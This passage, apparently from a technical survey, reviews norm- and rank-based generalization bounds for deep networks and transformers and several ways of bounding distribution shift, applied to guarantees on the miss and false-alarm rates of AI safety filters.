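
Golowich and colleagues removed the bound's explicit dependence on depth, so depth affects it only through the norms. Let M again be the product of the Frobenius norms. The d ratios ‖W_j‖_F/‖W_j‖ are all at least 1, and their product is M/L. If M/L is moderate and the network is deep, some ratios must be very close to 1. With M/L = 100, for example, at least one of the first 50 layers has a ratio of at most 1.10. A weight matrix with a ratio this close to 1 stretches one direction much more than all the others.

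The proof replaces that matrix with a rank-one matrix that keeps only its strongest direction. If the matrix is chosen from the first r layers, this changes any score by at most BL·√(4 ln(M/L)/r). The lower layers now pass on only a single number, so the network is a shallow network with one output, followed by a function of one variable. Functions of one variable with a bounded Lipschitz constant form a small class, however many layers compute them, so the depth above the replaced matrix no longer matters.

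A larger r makes the replacement more accurate but leaves a deeper network to bound. The shallow part contributes about √(r/m) and the replacement about 1/√r, and the two balance when r is about √m. Both are then about m^(−1/4). If Γ is a lower limit on L for the class, the final bound on the complexity of the loss is of order

(BM/γ) · min{ (ln m)^(3/4) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / m^(1/4), √(d/m) },

where the logarithms count as at least 1. Halving the first expression takes 16 times as many examples, and halving the second takes only four times as many. With 100,000 examples, the first is smaller only for networks of more than about 12,000 layers. The depth-free bound is a result about what is possible in principle, and for any realistic filter the √d bound is the better one. Golowich and colleagues also applied the method to the spectral bound, where, with Frobenius norms limited too, the rate falls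 to m^(−1/8).

Sellke's refinement of the √d bound is more useful at realistic depths. The √d bound uses the product of all the Frobenius norms to limit the effect of reversing one coin. But at layer j, reversing a coin changes the signed sum by at most 2B‖W₁‖⋯‖W_j‖, which involves only spectral norms. One can therefore stop peeling at a chosen layer, use this smaller limit, and start again. If each layer's Frobenius norm is √2 times its spectral norm, stopping at every layer adds 1.18, 0.83, 0.59 and so on to the factor. The total stays below 5.1 at any depth, whereas the √d bound has a factor of 12.8 at 100 layers.

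### What no norm bound can avoid

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. Its Schatten p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers, which is the Frobenius norm for p = 2 and, in the limit p = ∞, the spectral norm. Golowich and colleagues considered networks whose layers have Schatten p-norms of at most M_p(1), …, M_p(d). For some choice of data, activation and loss, the complexity is at least of order

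(B/(γ√m)) · M_p(1)⋯M_p(d) · h^max(0, 1/2−1/p).

The product of norms appears for every p. For Frobenius norms the width drops out, but for spectral norms a factor of √h remains, which is 64 at width h = 4,096. Limiting spectral norms alone therefore cannot give a size-independent bound, so the spectral bounds need their correction terms or something similar.

A diagonal matrix shows where the √h comes from. Let its h diagonal entries lie between 0 and M, so its spectral norm is at most M. Place m/h inputs of length B along each of h perpendicular directions, and let a fixed final function return the largest coordinate of the output. The score in direction j is B times the j-th entry, so the matrix can fit each group of coins separately, with an entry of M if the group has more heads than tails and 0 otherwise. The typical surplus of heads or tails in a group is √(m/h), so the average match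 over all h groups is of order BM√(h/m), which is √h times that of a linear scorer. If the Frobenius norm were limited to M instead, the entries could average only about M/√h, which would cancel the factor of √h.

Bartlett and colleagues give a lower bound without the √h for any data and for ReLU networks with a single output. It is proportional to L, the product of the weight matrices' separate norms. The norm of the product matrix W_d⋯W₁ cannot replace L, because that matrix can be zero while the network, with ReLUs between its layers, computes a nonzero function.

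These lower bounds concern the worst networks in a class defined by norms. They do not rule out a bound that uses more information about the trained network. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants.

### Measuring from the starting weights

A bound that depends on the size of a fine-tuned filter's weights counts everything inherited from the original language model, even if fine-tuning changed little of it. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem permits a remedy, because the numerator of a_j may use W_j − R_j instead of W_j, where R_j is any reference matrix that does not depend on the training sample. They had in mind image networks whose layers stay close to the identity. For a filter, R_j can be the original language model's weight matrix, provided that the labelled prompts were not in that model's training text.

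Suppose fine-tuning changes each of 12 matrices by an amount whose (2,1)-norm is 1% of the matrix's spectral norm. The bracket then falls from at least 42 to 0.42. But L still uses the full matrices, because a small change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If every layer has spectral norm 2, L is 4,096, and with γ = 1 and 100,000 examples the term is 5.4 before constants and logarithms. The PAC-Bayes bound can also use distance from the starting weights, by centring the prior on them, but it has the same weakness.

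The Frobenius distance from the starting weights does not give width-free bounds in general, even for one layer with a fixed function on top, although it does when the starting weights are zero. One counterexample has m inputs xᵢ = (e₀ + eᵢ)/√2, where e₀, …, e_m are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The starting matrix copies coordinate i to unit i, for i from 1 to m, and so has spectral norm 1. The layer also has 2^m units with zero weights, one for each way of labelling the m inputs.

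To fit a labelling, training adds one weight of 1 from coordinate 0 to that labelling's unit. The fixed function adds the output of a copying unit i to that of a labelling unit, and returns the largest such sum over the pairs in which the labelling marks input i as harmful. Every harmful input then scores √2 and every harmless one 1/√2. The class can therefore fit any labels on m inputs while staying within Frobenius distance 1 of the starting matrix. If the starting matrix were zero, training would also have to build the copying weights, whose Frobenius norm is √m, and a fixed limit on the distance would prevent that.

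This rules out a bound that holds at every width and depends only on the Frobenius distance and the starting spectral norm. The result is limited, though, because the construction needs more than 2^m units to fit m inputs. A layer of 4,096 units can therefore fit only 11 inputs this way, and a bound that grows with the logarithm of the width remains possible.

### Transformers

The bounds so far apply to networks that take a single vector. A fine-tuned filter is a transformer, which takes a sequence of T tokens. In each layer, attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence, using the softmax function to turn relevance scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. One could join the T vectors into a single input vector, but its Euclidean norm could be √T times that of one token's vector, which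 would multiply the bound by 64 for a prompt of 4,096 tokens.

In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), Edelman, Goel and colleagues reduced this factor to a logarithm. Because the softmax weights sum to 1, changing every relevance score by at most ε moves the average by at most 2Bε, however many tokens there are. A cover therefore only has to be accurate on each token of each example, which is mT vectors instead of m, and the logarithm of the covering number grows only with ln(mT).

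Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task. A transformer reads T random bits and must learn that the label is the AND of three of them, whose positions are hidden. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T. With 400 bits, a transformer overfitted 100 examples but learned the rule from 200. The theory assumes fixed positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. If training can change them freely, the logarithm of the covering number may grow in proportion to T.

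Depth is a more serious problem. The logarithm of the covering number contains a factor of C^O(d), where d is the depth and C is the limit on each spectral norm times the activation's Lipschitz constant. This factor grows exponentially with depth unless C is at most 1, even though the analysis includes a form of layer normalisation that keeps every token's vector within length 1. Without it, the dependence on the spectral norms would be worse.

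Trauger and Tewari later removed sequence length from the bound entirely by limiting the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries. In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) compare this result with the published 2022 version of Edelman and colleagues' bound, which limits (2,1)-norms. Both bounds contain C^d·d^(3/2) times the relevant norm. Neither has an explicit power of the width, but both norms typically grow with width.

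A bound can be independent of sequence length only if the weights are limited in some way. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, for transformers with arbitrary real weights. With K parameters, d layers and sequence length T, the VC dimension is at most of order dK·ln(TK). A nearly matching lower bound shows that ln T multiplies dK rather than being added separately. The proof uses hard attention, in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, and no layer normalisation. Because the bound grows with K, counting parameters is no more useful for large transformers than for other large networks.

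The newest bounds combine norms with rank, the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix of width N and rank k has only about 2kN free parameters. When a class has few parameters, the size of its cover depends mainly on how many there are, and only logarithmically on the required accuracy, so amplification by later layers increases the bound much less. For ordinary networks with exactly low-rank weights, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* gives a sample requirement of order d³ plus d times the sum, over layers, of the rank times the input and output widths. It also notes that most research on trained networks finds low rank in the activations, whereas the theorem requires low-rank weights.

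Sakai and Imaizumi applied this approach to transformers. They split each matrix into a low-rank part, containing the singular values above some threshold, and a remainder with a small Frobenius norm. An index between 0 and 2 sets the balance for each matrix, where 0 counts only rank and 2 uses the Frobenius norm. The developer may choose the index after training. If every matrix has rank at most k and the spectral-norm limits are treated as constants, the complexity is of order √(dkN/m), up to logarithmic factors that include ln T, and no longer contains the factor C^d.

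Such a bound is still too large for a fine-tuned filter. Sakai and Imaizumi's model has three matrices per layer, so a transformer with 32 layers and N = 4,096 would have 96 matrices. Even if all of them had rank 1, the leading term for 100,000 examples would be 2.0 before constants and logarithms. They expect their absolute bounds to be vacuous at the scale of BERT Miniatures, a family of small public transformers on which they compared growth rates. The best index was 0 for every matrix in those models, partly because the attention heads' design already limits the rank to 64. Sakai and Imaizumi's theoretical model also omits multiple attention heads and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output).

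*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) instead improves the rate in m. According to Sakai and Imaizumi, its bounds fall as 1/m. They apply to the excess risk, which is the trained filter's risk minus that of the best function in the class. A filter can therefore have a small excess risk and still have a high error rate if the best function in the class is poor.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms of m. For transformers, "width" means N.

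| Bound | Norms that multiply across layers | Other dependence on depth | Dependence on width | Sequence length | Rate in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, √d bound | Frobenius | √d | none | not covered | m^(−1/2) |
| Sellke | Frobenius | often none | none | not covered | m^(−1/2) |
| Golowich and colleagues, depth-free | Frobenius | none | none | not covered | m^(−1/4) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral | at least d^(3/2) | logarithmic, and through a_j, which can reach h | not covered | m^(−1/2) |
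| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | spectral | at least d^(3/2) | at least √h | not covered | m^(−1/2) |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2022 version | spectral | d^(3/2) | logarithmic, and through the (2,1)-norm | logarithmic | m^(−1/2) |
| Trauger and Tewari | spectral | d^(3/2) | through the sum of absolute weights | none | m^(−1/2) |
| Sakai and Imaizumi, rank at most k | none | √d | √(kN) | logarithmic | m^(−1/2) |

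## Adding a bound on the difference between training and live traffic

The mismatch term still needs a limit, and each way of bounding it rests on a different assumption about how far the live distribution Q can stray from the training distribution P. Most of the theory comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that meet different data from those they learned from. (Several papers in this field use P for live data and Q for training data. The letters here keep their earlier meaning.)

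### Total variation

A filter's mistakes form an event, namely the set of pairs (x, y) on which its verdict is wrong. The probability of that event can differ between P and Q by at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q), so

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q).

If the error on P is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the error on Q is at most 6%. The mismatch term does not depend on the filter's depth or weights.

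*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) divides the difference into the distance between the inputs alone and how often an input's correct label differs between training and live use. If the inputs are 0.05 apart and the labels differ on 2% of requests, the limit in the example rises to 8%. Both this paper and *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) define distance as twice the total variation, so distances from such papers need halving before they go into the formula above.

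Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond a bound based on total variation. First, no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of total variation without further assumptions about the distributions. Two samples of 100,000 prompts will have few prompts in common even if both come from the same source, so comparing them directly would put the distance near 1 whether or not the distribution had changed. Second, total variation is defined over every possible event, but a filter of a given design can make mistakes only on some of them.

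### A distance restricted to the class of classifiers

Their alternative considers only events on which two classifiers in the class disagree. For classifiers h and h′, compare how often they disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q, and let D be the largest difference over all pairs. D is never larger than the total variation distance. (Their "HΔH-divergence" is 2D.) The bound is

error on Q ≤ error on P + D + λ,

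where λ is the smallest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single classifier in the class achieves. This λ has nothing to do with the free parameter in the exponential argument for depth.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. When the filter h is wrong about a live request, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most D. On P, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors on P. The errors of h* on P and Q add up to λ, so the error of h on Q is at most its error on P plus D plus λ. With 1% error on P, D = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, the error on Q is at most 8%.

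Developers can estimate D from unlabelled traffic, because they don't need the correct label to see whether two classifiers disagree. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues turn the estimate into a classification problem. The developer mixes equal numbers of training and live prompts and looks for the best rule for telling them apart, among rules of the form "h and h′ disagree". If that rule is wrong on a share e of the mixture, the measured D is 1 − 2e, so a rule that is right 90% of the time gives 0.8. Finding the best rule is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice developers settle for a good one. This can only underestimate D, so the method can reveal a large difference but cannot certify that the difference is small.

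The theorem also adds a term for sampling error. With m′ unlabelled prompts from each side, this term is 4√((2V·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′), where V is the VC dimension, which for the linear probe equals its parameter count of 5,377. With 100,000 prompts from each side, the term is 4.6, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 350 million prompts from each side.

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) improved this part of the theory by replacing the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, so limits on weight norms help here too. Suppose a probe has weights of length at most 10, and a ramp of width 1 maps its scores to between 0 and 1. With 100,000 prompts each from training and live traffic, the sharper of the paper's two constants gives an uncertainty of about 28 points, which is still large but no longer vacuous.

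Their measure of mismatch, the discrepancy, equals D when the loss simply counts mistakes, and it also works for other losses. Their bound on live error has a different shape from the previous one. Let h_P and h_Q be the best classifiers in the class on P and on Q. Then

error on Q ≤ error of h_Q on Q + disagreement of h and h_P on P + D + disagreement of h_P and h_Q on P.

Suppose one classifier is best on both distributions, with 2% error on each, and training finds it. The discrepancy bound gives 2% plus D, while the bound with λ gives 6% plus D because it counts the 2% error three times. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the discrepancy bound can be tighter in some plausible scenarios, but that the two bounds are closely related.

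Neither bound can be computed without labels from live traffic. Two hospitals could send a filter exactly the same requests when only one of them wants medical questions blocked. The training data and unlabelled traffic would be identical for both, and so would D, but λ would differ. Changing the class of classifiers doesn't solve this. A larger class can lower λ, but it has more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, which can raise D.

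A small labelled sample from live traffic helps. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider training on a weighted sum of errors, with weight α on live examples and 1 − α on the original ones. The weighted error differs from the live error by at most (1 − α)(D + λ), so with α = 0.5 the 7 points of mismatch in the example become 3.5. However, random error increases because half of the weight is now on a few live examples. Without live labels, λ stays in the guarantee. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard goal in domain adaptation as an error equal to the best achievable training error plus λ.

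### Density ratios

The bounds so far add something to the error on P, which is awkward when that error is small. An alternative is to multiply it. The density ratio r(x) is how many times likelier an input is under Q than under P, and here it will compare live harmful requests with harmful training examples. Suppose that this ratio never exceeds M (a cap on the ratio from now on, no longer a product of norms). Each kind of missed request is then at most M times as common in live use, so

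miss rate on Q ≤ M · miss rate on P.

With M = 10, a miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. The same assumption allows a total variation distance of 0.9, because live requests could all come from one tenth of the training distribution. The additive bound on the miss rate would then be 91%.

This assumption fails if users send a kind of harmful request that the training distribution doesn't contain at all, because the ratio is then infinite. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of modern high-dimensional problems. A developer can allow for some of them. If a share η of live harmful requests falls outside the region where the cap holds, the live miss rate is at most η plus M times the training miss rate. With η = 5%, M = 10 and a training miss rate of 1%, the bound is 15%.

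A limit on the average size of the ratio is a weaker assumption than a cap. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over P, and it is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The miss rate on Q is the average over P of r(x) times an indicator that equals 1 on missed requests and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of the average of r(x)² times the square root of the miss rate on P. The average of r(x)² is 1 + χ², so

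miss rate on Q ≤ √((1 + χ²) · miss rate on P).

At χ² = 3, a miss rate of 1% in training could rise to at most √(4 × 0.01), or 20%, in live traffic. *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (2024) gives a slightly tighter limit of p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)) for a miss rate p on P, which is about 18% in this case. Live traffic reaches this limit if the requests that the filter misses are about 18 times more likely in use than in training, and the probabilities of all other requests fall in equal proportion. Users who search for requests that the filter misses would push traffic in that direction.

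Because of the square root, guaranteeing a live miss rate of at most 10% at χ² = 3 requires the filter's miss rate on P to be at most 0.25%. The quantity 1 + χ² is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) use the Rényi family of divergences in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* to study classifiers that combine several training sources.

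A developer who knows the ratio r(x) itself, and not just a limit on it, can weight each training example by r(x). The average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on live traffic, Q, as long as the correct labels have not changed. This is importance weighting, and weighted conformal methods, which certify a finished classifier, use the same ratios. The weights make the estimate noisier. At χ² = 3, the 50,000 harmful examples in the running example carry about as much information as 12,500 unweighted ones. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved in 2010 that guarantees are possible even for unbounded weights, provided that their second moment, 1 + χ², is finite.

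In practice, nobody knows the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that it is unbounded but known exactly. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that if a universal constant bounds the ratio, estimating it may be redundant. The first formula in this part shows why, since ordinary training already controls the live error up to the factor M.

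A sample can't confirm a cap on the ratio of live frequency to training frequency either. Suppose one harmful training prompt in ten million uses some trick, and one live harmful request in 1,000 does. The ratio is 10,000, but a training set with 50,000 harmful prompts will almost certainly contain no example of the trick.

### Agreement on the relevant features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that distances between whole distributions also count changes that don't matter. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red, and then receives a photo in which that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a practical classifier to fail on such a photo. But if every new photo has a yellow pixel, the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. D can also reach its maximum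 if some pair of classifiers in the class disagrees exactly when the pixel is yellow.

Their theorem treats an input as a list of n features and assumes that the correct labelling rule uses at most k of them. The developer must also choose a classifier that uses at most k features. Let A be the set of features that either the rule or the classifier uses. Whether the two agree on an input depends only on the features in A. So if P and Q give those features the same joint distribution, the classifier has the same error on both, even if P and Q differ on the other features.

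We still need to make the error on P small. By standard sampling theory, a number of examples of order (V + k·ln n)/ε is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the permitted error and V is the VC dimension of the classifiers on k features. The term k·ln n accounts for having to find the right k features among n. For linear classifiers that use 10 of 4,096 features, V is 11 and k·ln n is about 83, so about 9,400 examples are enough for an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

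The set A must include the classifier's own features as well as those that determine the correct label. If P and Q agreed only on the latter, a classifier in the pixel example could learn to answer correctly when the pixel is red and reverse its answer when it is yellow. It would fit the training photos perfectly and be wrong on every new one. Sparsity helps by limiting A to at most 2k features.

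An activation probe usually has nonzero weights on all the coordinates of its input, so it isn't sparse in this sense. But its score w·x depends only on the component of x along w, and Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version for classifiers that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. In this version, P and Q must agree on the subspace spanned by the directions that the probe and the correct rule use. For a linear probe, this weakens the assumption about mismatch but does not reduce the number of training examples, which still grows with the full number of dimensions.

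Training and live traffic don't have to agree exactly on A either. Suppose that any event about the features in A with live probability at least ε is at least ρ times as likely in training. The theorem for a perfectly learnable rule still holds, but needs about 1/ρ times as many examples. When no classifier in the class is perfect, the limit on live error becomes (opt + λ)/ρ + ε, where opt is the lowest error on P that the class achieves. This limit again includes λ, which can't be estimated without live labels. For opt = 1%, λ = 2% and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 6% plus ε.

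Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with United States census data. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the sizes of the weights controlled how many the model used. Balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on the two income groups) in Texas fell from 86.8% with about 100 columns to 77.3% with about 700, although accuracy on unseen Californians remained near 87.6%. Some of the columns added beyond the first 100 or so had distributions that differed more between the states.

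The experiment shows an association between sparsity and transfer, but it doesn't test the theorem's condition, because the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features. The authors compared the columns one at a time and didn't know which features the correct rule uses. Developers of safety filters have a worse version of this problem, since nobody can list the features that make a request harmful.

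### What no algorithm can do without live labels

The bounds with D and λ apply to filters trained in the ordinary way. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift alone, which assumes that the correct label of each input stays the same, is not enough to guarantee good performance on live traffic, even for an algorithm that also studies the unlabelled live traffic.

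A version of their first example places 2,000 possible requests along a line, alternating between live and training requests. Every training request is harmless and every live request is harmful. No request occurs in both distributions, so no request has two labels, and covariate shift holds. The class contains the filters that flag everything to the left of some threshold. Two such filters disagree on an interval, and because the requests alternate, the shares of P and Q in any interval differ by at most 0.001, so D is at most 0.001. A filter that flags nothing makes no mistakes in training but misses every live request. The bound reflects this failure only through λ, which is 0.999.

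The general proof compares two possible worlds with the same training data and the same live inputs, but opposite labels on the live inputs. An algorithm without live labels receives the same information in both worlds, so it produces the same filter. If the filter is right about a live request in one world, it is wrong about it in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. For algorithms that make random choices, or whose result depends on the sample, this happens with probability at least one half. This result holds however much training data and unlabelled live traffic the algorithm receives.

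Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used this argument to show that covariate shift combined with only a small D or only a small λ is insufficient. A small D and a small λ together are sufficient, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing in the worst case.

They also examined reweighting the training sample to resemble live traffic, which Mansour and colleagues had proposed in 2009 to reduce the discrepancy. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those between 0.7 and 0.9 are harmless while the rest are harmful. Live inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the filter again flags everything below a threshold. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, where the training error is 10%, so the filter passes every live request. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the filter flags every live request. If live requests are harmful, as training inputs in the same range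 are, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to 0%. If their labels have flipped, reweighting raises the error from 0% to 100%. The unlabelled traffic is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether reweighting will help.

These constructions may look artificial, since P and Q often have no inputs in common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues reply that giving each missing input a tiny probability would fix this without changing the conclusions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under covariate shift, with very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the live task. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which helps, but the number of possible prompts is enormous.

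The theorems describe the worst case among all pairs of distributions that satisfy their assumptions, and real traffic may not be the worst case. They do show that a guarantee requires a further assumption, and that unlabelled traffic cannot confirm that assumption.

### Why rare harm changes the assumption

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful in both the training distribution and live traffic (π = 0.001), and harmless requests have the same distribution in both. If users replace every harmful request with a kind absent from the training data, the total variation distance between P and Q is only 0.001. The bound correctly implies that overall error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the miss rate can rise from 1% to 100%.

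The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write TV₁ for the distance between the harmful requests in P and those in Q, and TV₀ for the distance between the harmless ones. When π is the same in both distributions,

TV(P, Q) = π·TV₁ + (1 − π)·TV₀.

A developer who knows only that the joint distance is at most t can conclude that TV₁ is at most t/π. To guarantee that the miss rate rises by no more than 5 points, t would have to be at most 0.00005.

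The bound with D and λ is no better. If the class includes a filter that flags nothing, λ is at most 0.002, because that filter is wrong on only 0.1% of requests in each distribution. A small λ is therefore not evidence that any filter detects harm in both distributions. Even if the harmful requests changed completely, D would change by at most 0.001. By the VC bound given earlier, estimating D that precisely for the linear probe would take about 5 trillion prompts from each distribution.

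Developers usually avoid training on such unbalanced data, but balancing it creates the opposite problem. If half of the training examples are harmful but only one in 1,000 live requests is, the probability that a request is harmful is 0.5 under P and 0.001 under Q. The total variation distance is therefore 0.499, even if the content of harmful and harmless requests stays the same. This makes the bound on overall error nearly useless, although a pure label shift like this one doesn't change the classifier's error rate on either harmful or harmless requests.

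D has the same problem. A filter with 1% misses and 1% false alarms flags 50% of the balanced training set and 1.1% of live traffic. A filter that flags nothing disagrees with it on those same shares of requests, so D is at least 0.489. A cap on the joint density ratio is also misleading. A harmful request that is equally common among harmful requests in both settings has a joint ratio of 0.002, while a harmless request that is equally common among harmless requests in both has a ratio of 1.998. A joint cap of 2 therefore allows almost no change among harmless requests, but lets some harmful requests be 1,000 times as common among harmful requests in live traffic as in training.

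The assumption must therefore be made separately for harmful and harmless traffic:

miss rate on Q ≤ miss rate on P + TV₁, and

false alarm rate on Q ≤ false alarm rate on P + TV₀.

The share of harmful requests no longer matters. Either line can use a density ratio instead of a distance. λ is zero if the class includes a filter that flags everything, since that filter never misses a harmful request in either distribution. The difficult term is now D, because it compares harmful requests in the training set with harmful requests in live traffic, which somebody must first identify.

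The limit on the live miss rate depends heavily on the choice of assumption, as two possible shifts show. In the first, live harmful requests concentrate evenly on one quarter of the harmful training distribution, so TV₁ = 0.75, the ratio is at most 4 and χ² = 3. In the second, 5% of live harmful requests are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged. The table gives the limit when the miss rate on P is 1% and when it is 11.8%, which is what the running example can guarantee for its linear probe if the measured part is 1%.

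| Bound | First shift, from 1% | First shift, from 11.8% | Second shift, from 1% | Second shift, from 11.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 76% | 87% | 6% | 17% |
| Cap on the density ratio | 4% | 47% | none | none |
| Chi-squared | 20% | 69% | none | none |

Density ratios work well when live traffic contains the same kinds of input as the training data in different proportions, but they fail on new kinds of input. Total variation handles new inputs well and changes in proportion poorly. Multiplying by a density ratio also enlarges the complexity and confidence terms, so a density-ratio bound helps only when the guarantee on P is already tight.

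A developer can bound the false alarm rate on Q with almost no assumptions and without labelling any requests. The rate is at most the share of live requests that the filter flags, divided by 1 − π. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so if harmful requests are rare, its false alarm rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

No similar count exists for misses, because a missed request looks like the rest of the traffic that passed. At π = 0.001, reviewers would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen requests to find each harmful one, so the mismatch assumption is harder to check for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Harmful requests are also more likely to change in response to the filter, since people alter their inputs to get the decision they want. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models this behaviour in loan applicants.

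## Bounding how far each input can move

Total variation and density ratios treat two inputs as either identical or different. If every live activation vector were a training vector moved by 0.01 in some new direction, both measures would reach their worst values, even though many filters would give nearly the same scores as before. A different kind of assumption limits how far inputs move instead of how much their frequencies change.

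### Wasserstein distance

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which the training input x follows P and the live input x′ follows Q. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance between x and x′ over all couplings. For example, suppose P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and Q puts half at 0.1 and half at 1.3. Pairing 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.3 gives an average distance of 0.2, and the opposite pairing gives 1.1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

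The usual convention treats a harmful input and a harmless one as infinitely far apart. The distance between P and Q is then infinite whenever they contain different shares of harmful inputs, so the developer again has to treat harmful and harmless traffic separately.

Let ε be the Wasserstein distance. Moving an input by t changes a ReLU network's score by at most Lt, where L is again the product of the spectral norms, so the ramp loss changes by at most Lt/γ. Averaging this over the pairs in the best coupling gives

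error on Q ≤ ramp risk on P + (L/γ)·ε.

The ramp risk appears on the right-hand side because the plain count of mistakes has no Lipschitz constant. It needs no separate bound, since the margin bound already limits the ramp risk on P.

Larger weight norms now increase both the complexity term and the mismatch term. More training examples reduce only the complexity term. The table shows the mismatch term for a 12-layer network with γ = 1.

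| Spectral norm of each layer | L | Cost of a distance of 0.01 | Distance that costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 1.3 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 41 | 0.00001 |

A larger margin γ would reduce the mismatch term, which depends on L and γ only through the ratio L/γ. But if any training example reaches the margin, γ can be at most BL, so L/γ is at least 1/B. The mismatch term is then at least ε/B, the distance as a fraction of the largest input length.

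For the linear probe in the running example, with weights of length 10 and γ = 1, a distance of 0.01 raises the guaranteed miss rate by 10 percentage points, from 11.8% to 21.8%. A shift of this size in live traffic can raise the actual miss rate by just as much. If the harmful requests all have margins of exactly 1, moving a tenth of them by 0.1 directly against the probe's weights gives an average displacement of 0.01 and lowers each moved request's score to 0, so the filter misses them.

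### Concave certificates

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the loss could rise at its steepest possible rate over any distance. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces this straight line with a curve that can flatten. Let G(t) be the largest rise in loss that moving any one training example by at most t can cause. Let C be the lowest concave curve that lies on or above G. If the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and Q is at most ε, then

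average loss on Q ≤ average loss on the sample + C(ε).

The proof takes one more step than the proof of the Lipschitz bound. Moving an example by t increases its loss by at most C(t). Because C is concave, the average of C over all the displacements is at most C of the average displacement, which is at most C(ε). If G stays below a straight line, so does C, and the Lipschitz bound follows as a special case.

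The curve also works when the loss simply counts mistakes. Suppose the filter classifies every training example correctly, and each lies at least a distance r from the decision boundary. G is then 0 up to r and at most 1 afterwards, so C(ε) is at most ε/r. In the 12-layer network with spectral norms of 1.5, a margin of 1 guarantees only that r is at least 1/130. If r were actually 0.1, the concave certificate would reduce the penalty at ε = 0.01 from 1.3 to 0.10.

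Finding r in a deep network is hard, and Chu acknowledges that calculating G exactly is often intractable. Chu instead bounds each layer with its own concave curve and composes the curves. For sigmoid and tanh activations, softmax and normalisation layers, this gives a tighter bound than Lipschitz constants do. For ReLU and linear layers, the curve is the same straight line as before, so the bound is no tighter for the linear probe or the ReLU networks in the running example.

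Even with tanh, Chu's curve improves little on the Lipschitz bound in a wide layer. With 4,096 units, the curve is 128·tanh(t/128) and the Lipschitz bound is t. The two agree to four decimal places at t = 1, and the curve is only 8% lower at t = 64. Chu's certificate was tighter than the Lipschitz one in a regression experiment that predicted travel times on Madrid's road network, but the neural network had only two layers of 16 tanh units.

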